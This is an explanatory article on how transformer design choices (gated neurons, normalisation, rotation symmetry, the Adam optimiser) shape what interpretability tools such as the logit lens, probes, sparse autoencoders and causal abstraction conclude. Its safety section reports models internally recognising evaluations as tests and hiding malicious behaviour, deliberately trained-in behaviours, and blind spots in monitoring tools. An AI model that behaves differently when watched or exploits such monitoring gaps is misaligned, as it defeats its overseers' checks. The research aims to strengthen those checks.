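# How the design of neural networks affects what interpretability methods conclude

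## How networks are built and what interpretability methods take for granted

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a body of examples. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, and do not need to. Interpretability researchers try to recover those mechanisms after training, commonly by splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it.

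A design assumption is something that a method or a researcher takes to be true of a network because of how its developers built or trained it. For example, a researcher who inspects a network one neuron at a time assumes that single neurons are sensible units of study, which depends partly on the mathematical operations around them. Design assumptions can become outdated. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found that existing tools for viewing neurons assume, often implicitly, a kind of neuron that many newer models no longer use.

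### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of released models last updated in April 2026, notes that their overall structure is still close to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

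Take the text "Paris is in" and follow the last token. The model looks up a vector for "in", a list of usually several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. At this point it holds little more than the identity of the token. A layer then updates it twice:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{norm}(x))$$

$$x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(x'))$$

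The attention step brings in information from other positions, perhaps that the text has mentioned Paris. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each position separately and might add something that favours "France". Every layer repeats these two updates with its own weights. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token.

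Each update is an addition, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the contribution of every component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the full sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Several interpretability tools only make sense because of this property.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work side by side. Each head compares the current position $i$ with every position $j$ up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. Its output is

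$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix and $x_j$ is the (normalised) vector at position $j$. The weights settle where the information comes from, and the matrix settles what part of it the head copies into the current position.

The step written as norm is a normalisation layer, which rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters the next block. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one component on the output depends on how large everything else in the stream is.

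Transformers differ in where they apply normalisation. Early ones put it after each block, and most later ones put it before, as in the equations above. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two current models that put RMSNorm before each block. The developers of A.X K2, a large Korean model, instead replaced the normalisation layers stacked around both blocks in its predecessor with what *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) calls "post-normalization gating". Their stated reasons were training stability and a simpler architecture.

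Many recent models also split each layer's MLP into many small MLPs, called experts, and use a router to send each token to a few of them. This design is called a mixture of experts (MoE). In each MoE layer of the smaller Laguna model, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token. The model has 33.4 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. If the router passes over an expert, that expert's neurons compute nothing for the token, which complicates any claim about what those neurons do on average.

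The optimiser, the rule that converts the model's errors on a batch of examples into changes to the weights, is another design choice, though it is not visible in the finished network. Training the same architecture on the same data with two different optimisers can produce different weights. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that Muon, a recent optimiser, makes it harder to get the first router close to an even split of tokens among experts. The test models have 32 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, and the router selects 4 for each token. With 65,536 tokens in a training step, an even split would give each expert 8,192.

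### What a neuron computes

In interpretability research on transformers, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP, and its output is a single number. In the original design, a neuron takes the dot product of the normalised residual stream with a weight vector, $w_{in} \cdot x$, and passes the result through an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then multiplies a second fixed vector, $w_{out}$, by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. A ReLU neuron therefore adds either nothing or a positive multiple of $w_{out}$.

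Current models mostly use gated neurons instead, in a form that goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Here each neuron has three weight vectors, and the vector it adds to the stream is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\;(w_{in} \cdot x)\; w_{out}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU, called Swish in some papers, is a smoothed ReLU. It is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The first factor acts as a gate. The second, called the value in this section, has no activation function and can be arbitrarily negative.

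So the product can take either sign. With a gate input of 2, the neuron's activation is about 5.3 for a value of 3 and about −5.3 for a value of −3, which changes the stream by the same amount in the opposite direction. With a gate input of −1, the activations are smaller, about −0.8 for a value of 3 and about +0.8 for a value of −3, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Gerstner and Schütze point out that the four sign combinations can have quite different functions within one neuron.

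A neuron's main effect can come from its negative activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that contributes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron activates, which is the kind of description much of the earlier work relied on, does not mention John.

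### The tools and their assumptions

Attribution maps score the parts of an input by their influence on a chosen output. Some use the gradient, which measures how much the output would move if a token's vector changed slightly. Others delete a token and record how far the output's probability falls. The gradient method relies on the network's response being roughly linear near the input; where the response has levelled off, an important token can get a score near zero. Deletion relies on the network behaving normally on text with a token missing, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that such unnatural inputs can produce unnatural predictions.

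A related technique, direct logit attribution, scores components instead of tokens. For example, a researcher can multiply one attention head's output by the unembedding vector for "France" to find how much that head raised the token's score. This relies on the residual stream being a sum of component outputs. The researcher must also treat the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling, although its divisor changes with every input.

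A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Most probes are linear, so they assume that the network stores the property along a direction in activation space. This assumption is modest and often workable. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned the task itself, so some researchers repeat the training with randomised labels as a control.

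The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. The researcher takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, and sees which tokens come out on top:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. It assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, so that a direction that means "France" in the final layer also means it in the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on Anthropic's Claude models, reports that this approximation is reasonable in late layers and degrades in earlier ones. The paper proposes a correction, the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to each layer's activation affect the final layer, averages this over a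 thousand prompts, and applies the resulting matrix $J_\ell$ before the normalisation. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens recovers readable words at depths where the logit lens gives none.

Ablation and activation patching intervene on the network instead of only reading from it. To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output, for instance with zeros or with its average, and measures how the prediction changes. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run. For example, copying the right MLP activation from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" may make the model answer "France" instead of "Italy". This is much better evidence of cause than a probe can give. Both methods still assume that one part can change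 while the rest of the network works as before. But later layers sometimes compensate for an ablated component, which makes it look less important than it was. An activation set to zero may also be one that the network never produces in ordinary use.

Researchers use feature visualisation to find out what a given unit responds to. In image models, they can generate a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. In language models, they usually search a large body of text for the passages that activate it most. The method assumes that a single unit is meaningful to study. This requires a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or the training makes the network's individual coordinates special. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately gives the MLP such a basis, and Ferrando and colleagues explain why this makes neurons more likely to be individually meaningful.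 The method also assumes that the strongest activations are typical of the rest, which may not be true.

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs that look unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is that a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, may lie along a direction that combines many neurons. A stronger hypothesis is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. If a network does this, some neurons must take part in representing several features. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can also be polysemantic.

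Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to superposition. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of the network under study as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the entries in use, in the hope that each entry will correspond to one feature. This method assumes that the activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, but an SAE will produce a dictionary even if they are not. It also leaves part of the activations unexplained. Ferrando and colleagues cite early measurements in which this part was between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance, and others in which it shifted the model's predictions far more than random noise did.

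For some years, learned dictionaries replaced neurons as the usual unit of study. Late in 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used evidence from a current mixture-of-experts model to argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are good units after all, and that using learned dictionaries means studying a proxy when researchers could study the model itself.

### Three routes from design to conclusion

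An architecture or training recipe can affect researchers' conclusions in three ways, each of which needs a different check.

A network's design can change what it learns. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an early image model in whose last layer researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model is trained with a set of ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. The two networks differ in their weights and in what their neurons do. Finding such a difference requires retraining, because studying the original network cannot show what another design would have learned.

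The design can also change what a tool displays without changing the function the network computes. If only matrix multiplication separates two layers, a researcher can rotate the activations between them and undo the rotation in the next matrix. Every output stays the same, but a neuron-by-neuron display looks entirely different. A researcher can find this problem without retraining by rewriting the network in an equivalent form and running the tool again.

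A tool may also rely on a property that the network lacks. Gerstner and Schütze describe an example from the last layer of OLMo-7B-0424, an open language model. One neuron there has an output vector that closely matches the token "again", but its activations show a link to "again" only when its gate and value are both negative, which happens 17.34 per cent of the time. Many of those activations fall on the word "once", as in "once again". In 67.7 per cent of cases the gate is positive and the value negative, and the strongest of these activations tend to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both factors are negative, the activation is positive, but SiLU keeps it small. A tool that lists the largest positive activations therefore mostly shows cases where both factors are positive, and the researchers saw no obvious pattern in those.

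Ungated neurons can pose a similar problem if the activation function is smooth. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes neurons whose behavior at inputs below zero is essential for helping models tell syntactic patterns apart. A researcher used to ReLU would treat these neurons as off at those inputs.

These routes can combine. In Cammarata's account of InceptionV1, the architecture made the late layers harder to interpret, and weak tools made them seem even harder to interpret than they were.

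### When the question is safety

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition among the field's main goals, and researchers now use several of these tools to do so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to Claude models during alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readouts, a sign that the model had internally recognised that it was being tested. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had stayed hidden. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use the neurons of open models to help an auditor find behaviours that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Their results also suggest that most of the "unlearning"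 methods tested hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

A wrong assumption about a network's design can lead such an audit to a false alarm or to false confidence that a mechanism has been found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

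For an auditor, missing something real is probably a worse error than finding something that isn't there. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, even the Jacobian lens gives noisy and mostly unreadable output, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence of harmlessness in those layers, or for concepts that take more than one token. An auditor who used a neuron viewer and looked only at the largest positive activations would also miss a harmful behaviour that ran through neurons like the "again" neuron.

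Auditors also can't count on the next model resembling the last. The Laguna team picked its architecture by comparing variants on a smaller model, and the A.X K2 team changed its normalisation between versions. Developers make such choices for performance and stable training, and a change that helps with either can remove a property that a safety tool depends on.

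## What mathematics says a design does and does not guarantee

A researcher can use algebra to check some design assumptions before training anything, such as the assumption that individual coordinates of the residual stream mean something. There is a short argument that they should not, because rotating the whole stream at once and undoing the rotation in the next matrix leaves the network's output unchanged.

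### The rotation argument

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and currently holds (3, 0). A neuron with the weight vector (2, 1) reads 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 from it. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes its vector to (2.12, 2.12). Rotating the neuron's weight vector by the same angle gives (0.71, 2.12), and the dot product is still 6. The vectors that components write to the stream must be rotated too. A component that used to add (0, 1) now adds (−0.71, 0.71), and the new total, (1.41, 2.83), is the old total, (3, 1), rotated by 45 degrees. The original and rotated networks produce the same output for every input, but someone inspecting the coordinates before that addition would have said that the original network used only one of them and the rotated network used both equally.

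The general version works for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the substitution for the stream $x$, the matrices that read it and the matrices that write to it:

$$\tilde{x} = Qx, \qquad \tilde{W}_{in} = W_{in}Q^\top, \qquad \tilde{W}_{out} = QW_{out}$$

Since $\tilde{W}_{in}\tilde{x} = W_{in}Q^\top Qx = W_{in}x$, every block receives the same numbers as before. Attention scores are unchanged for the same reason. RMSNorm still divides by the same quantity, because that quantity depends only on the vector's length, and (3, 1) and (1.41, 2.83) are equally long. The only condition is that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head share the same rotation (*ARO*, 2026). Engineers already use this freedom in *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates language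 models to remove outlying activations so that the models can run in 4-bit arithmetic.

Some parts of a transformer break the rotational symmetry, most importantly activation functions that act on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (2.83, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). We can still reorder the neurons inside an MLP without changing the function, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows, but a general rotation of them does change it, so MLP neurons have a privileged basis. The activation function does not give the residual stream a privileged basis, because the residual stream can be rotated freely while the neurons' inputs stay the same.

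Normalisation layers can break the symmetry in two ways. First, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes any component along the direction in which all entries are equal. This subtraction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but turns the rotated version, (0, 1.41), into (−0.71, 0.71). Second, both LayerNorm and RMSNorm usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if these gains stay in place and differ from one another, the only orthogonal changes left are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.

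However, rewriting the network removes both obstacles, the mean subtraction and the gains. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) expresses LayerNorm as a centring matrix followed by RMSNorm, and the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb both that matrix and the gains. The rewritten network computes the same function and allows every rotation, so the two operations make coordinates special only when the network is written in its original form.

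One useful test of an interpretability tool is whether its results stay the same when we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights so that the network still computes the same function. A linear probe passes because its direction can rotate with the stream, and the logit lens also passes. A sparse autoencoder passes if its dictionary rotates too, because its reconstruction error and sparsity penalty stay the same. Reading a single residual-stream coordinate fails. However, this symmetry applies only to the function the trained network computes. Training doesn't have to treat all directions alike, which may be why trained transformers often have a few coordinates with unusually large values.

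### Additive updates and linearity

John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* examines what the residual stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. The final vector is a sum of block outputs, each with a weight of one, but those outputs depend on each other. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ partway through, every later block gets a different input, so the final vector does not change by $v$ or by any simple function of $v$. Despite this, people often call the stream linear because each block adds its output to it, and they cite this linearity in support of the logit lens and of steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the stream to change a model's behaviour.

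Steering a residual stream more strongly in the same direction can reverse the effect, even though every update to the stream is an addition. Suppose a one-dimensional stream holds 3, and one later block adds −2 × ReLU(x − 4), where x is the stream's current value. Without steering, the block adds nothing and the result is 3. If we steer by +1, the stream holds 4, the block still adds nothing, and the result is 4. If we steer by +3, the stream holds 6, the block adds −4, and the result is 2, which is lower than without steering.

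Hewitt also points out that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its last activation is a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. Since every network has this property, it cannot support a method meant to work on transformers in particular.

The architecture does not guarantee that the logit lens is valid. The method applies the unembedding to a middle layer, which would be guaranteed to work only if the layers in between acted linearly, and they don't. The logits are, however, a linear function of the final normalised vector. Hewitt concedes that additive interventions on high-level concepts often work to some extent. He suggests that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information. He advises judging each method by its empirical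 results, such as whether steering works better than prompting.

Nonlinearity would explain why the logit lens works best in late layers, where few blocks remain. The Jacobian lens partly corrects for this, but is still a linear approximation.

### One task, many solutions

The architecture does single out some things, such as attention patterns, so coordinates are not a problem there. But a researcher may still learn little about the task from them. Wen, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), using strings of balanced brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook solution keeps a stack of open brackets, and earlier work had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last unmatched bracket.

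Their main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. For such a model to predict optimally on strings of any length, a bracket and its partner must cancel out in the second layer's attention output. If they left a small remainder, inserting more matched pairs into a string would add copies of it until, after normalisation, they drowned out the information about which bracket is still open. Conversely, a model that meets this balance condition can solve the task, given suitable embeddings and a large enough MLP.

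Uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, can satisfy the condition, so the condition does not require anything like a stack. After "[()", for example, the contributions of the two round brackets cancel and the square bracket's remains. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and the models reached more than 99 per cent accuracy.

Ordinary training did not favour the stack either. The researchers trained small one-head models on strings with two bracket types, using 40 random starting points for each design, and measured the squared difference between the models' attention patterns on a test string. The average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fixed the first layer to its minimal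 form and used one particular embedding, the average difference fell to 0.24. This tighter design made the patterns much more consistent, but most patterns learned with fixed first layers still did not look like a stack.

A second theorem covers any single weight matrix in a large enough random transformer. With high probability, there are two ways to delete weights from the network that give different functions but leave that matrix the same in both, so one could not distinguish the functions by inspecting the matrix alone. The theorem proves only that such pairs exist among pruned random networks and doesn't show that training produces them. The bracket results also don't rule out interpretable attention patterns. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that look at one component in isolation, and they say this criticism does not contradict work on whole circuits.

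Whole circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections that lead from inputs to output, also have an identifiability problem. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability determine a single explanation. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. This network is small enough to enumerate every circuit in it.

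They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons whose states matched its intermediate steps under intervention. They tested only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict each other about which computation takes place, or where.

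As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Training the same network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The number of explanations therefore depends partly on how large a network its designers choose for the task.

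Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. They also tested one larger, more realistic network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies real language models. It also finds that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for the same behaviour, but mostly where the model is uncertain. So the number of explanations for XOR is probably a poor guide to how ambiguous a large model's confident prediction is.

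Preferring the smallest circuit can still leave more than one explanation. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux and colleagues give a minimal example with two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that is on if either node is on. Either node alone explains the behaviour, and the two circuits are the same size. But forcing A on keeps the output on regardless of the input, which the explanation "only B matters" fails to predict. Only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts the result of every such intervention. Without these tests, they argue, researchers should report that either pathway suffices.

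### Matching networks to algorithms

If interventions can rule out false explanations, they are a natural basis for defining a good one, and causal abstraction uses them this way. It counts a network as implementing an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. For example, a model given "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One candidate algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. To test it, a researcher runs the model on a sentence with the other order, takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable, patches it into the original run, and checks whether the answer switches.

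That part rarely corresponds to a fixed set of neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and then map back. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Most researchers allow only rotations, but the definition permits other invertible functions.

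Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any algorithm passes the test and counts as an abstraction of the network. Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. Roughly, the activation still identifies the input completely, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and choose an activation that produces it. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

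In experiments, ordinary training also found such maps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored 100 per cent on the names task when applied to Pythia language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task. So in practice the problem extends beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly tracked the model's own accuracy.

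The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. An auditor could therefore reject many bogus matches by testing maps on held-out inputs. But the maps that scored perfectly on random networks had also passed a test on held-out inputs, which reused the training names. So the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that exposes bogus matches, such as by using new names.

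The obvious reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Philosophers of computation faced a similar problem decades ago. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall the "triviality arguments", which convinced many that a system needs more than a mapping from its physical states to computational ones to count as running a program. They treat the choice of admissible mappings as a central question and say it is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

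Restricting the maps to rotations makes a match informative again, since a rotation can't compute the answer by itself. But this restriction assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. Using raw neurons with no map makes an even stronger assumption, that neurons are a privileged basis. Either way, the conclusion depends on the assumption. A failed match may mean that the network does not use the algorithm, or that it stores the variable in a curved way that a rotation cannot isolate. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations, and researchers have found some concepts that networks seem to encode non-linearly.

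Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can connect two directions that are unrelated inside the model. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −3 for a male subject and +3 for a female one, and the second makes the next verb singular if negative and plural if positive. "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), so both take a singular verb. Replacing the man's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the woman's gives (0, 2), which makes the verb plural. This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb form, although only the second coordinate determines it.

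The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always do this when one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found a map that seemed to locate the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. Deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1. Other parts of the model may have compensated, as the researchers acknowledge, but such a small drop is fairly strong evidence that the model did not need those dimensions to add.

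### The geometry an SAE presupposes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not start from a candidate algorithm, but *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that they still assume something about how a network stores information. It locates this assumption in the encoder, the part of an SAE that decides which dictionary entries are active. Of the three common types of encoder it compares, ReLU and JumpReLU switch an entry on when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates passes a threshold, while TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

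A threshold on a weighted sum divides the space in two with a flat boundary, so an entry can respond to one concept alone only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts lie along one line, at distances 1, 3 and 5 from the origin. One entry can pick out the concept at 5 and another the concept at 1, but no single entry can pick out the one at 3. TopK is more flexible because whether an entry is active depends on the other entries, so it can separate concepts that differ in angle. But it activates the same number of entries on every input, which in effect assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

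Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial data, with clusters of points standing in for concepts. They scored each entry by F1, which combines how many of the concept's examples it catches with how few other examples it includes. In the first test, the best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored a perfect 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In the second, no single $k$ suited both simple and complicated concepts. The clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK accounted for 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension.

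They also built SpaDE, an SAE without these two limits, which activates entries according to how close the input lies to a set of learned reference points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, its best entries matched a few of the ten image classes perfectly, and it had the most class-specific entries of the four SAE types. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and with too much sparsity it can split one concept into special cases. The experiments also used only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas most concepts in ordinary text can occur together.

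If two SAEs find different concepts in the same model, the difference may come from their encoders. For example, some language models store the days of the week around a circle, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of recovering such a curved shape. An SAE that represents concepts as directions needs a fixed group of entries that together span the circle, while one that represents them as points places landmarks along it. Someone reading the entries one at a time would probably see a few vague "day" features in the first SAE and something close to a separate feature for each day in the second.

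## Retraining with a different optimiser or attention design

The rotation argument does not settle whether training makes some residual-stream coordinates special. Researchers can test this by training the same model twice, changing one ingredient, such as the optimiser, and comparing the results. If an odd pattern disappears after the change, the original ingredient helped to cause it, at least in a model of that size and kind.

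### A few oversized coordinates

Tim Dettmers, who works on compressing language models, reported that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these values appear in single coordinates. If the directions of a model's features were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all the coordinates. They reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point.

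That cut-off is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. Measured about the origin (the usual definition first subtracts the mean of the entries), the kurtosis of a vector $x$ with $d$ entries is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

Suppose a vector has 99 entries of size 1 and one of size 10. The average fourth power is 100.99 and the average square is 1.99, so the kurtosis is 100.99 / 1.99², or about 25.5. A random rotation preserves the vector's length but makes its entries look like draws from a bell curve, with a kurtosis of about 3. A value well above 3 therefore shows that the coordinates are special. A value of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because features whose own activations follow a bell curve would also give 3. Some papers subtract 3 and call the result excess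 kurtosis.

In the 200-million-parameter model, the activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3. Among the possible causes Elhage and colleagues considered, LayerNorm was an obvious candidate because its result depends on the choice of coordinates. They trained a second model with a version of LayerNorm that skipped the mean subtraction and used one learned gain for all coordinates. This model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

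The researchers next considered numerical precision as a possible cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses part of the small one. A model might avoid this by keeping large values in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated all the weights of the trained model at random, its loss hardly changed.

Precision could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every block used the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and undid it when it wrote back, so all the blocks shared one set of coordinates and the stream had another. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, so the blocks shared no coordinates. Both models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The outliers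 reappeared in the first model, in the coordinates that the blocks shared, but only slight traces remained in the second. So the model doesn't need the outliers, which arise when many layers work in the same coordinates.

That left the optimiser, Adam. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This evens out the step sizes separately for each coordinate, so the direction of the step depends on the coordinates used. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again moves along (1, 1), but in the original coordinates this is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because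 they had reached it by elimination and something else might have been responsible.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates weights in proportion to the gradient regardless of the coordinate system. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since kurtosis kept rising as training with Adam continued.

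SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of coordinates. To isolate the effect of that treatment, *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser called OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's averaging and division to the rotated gradient, and rotates the resulting step back. In GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 3.2 with plain SGD and 3.0 with OrthoAdam. The models trained with OrthoAdam predicted text almost as well as those trained with Adam, while those trained with plain SGD did clearly worse even after training eight times as long.

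These models also had a single-gain normalisation layer, and without it OrthoAdam did not prevent the outliers. With ordinary LayerNorm, kurtosis was 188.4 under OrthoAdam, compared with 244.7 under Adam. With an RMSNorm that has a separate gain for each coordinate, it was 380.9 under OrthoAdam and 230.4 under Adam. Elhage and colleagues had changed the normalisation but kept Adam, and the outliers remained. Either Adam or the per-coordinate gains seem able to produce outliers alone, so removing only one of them can wrongly suggest that it is not a cause.

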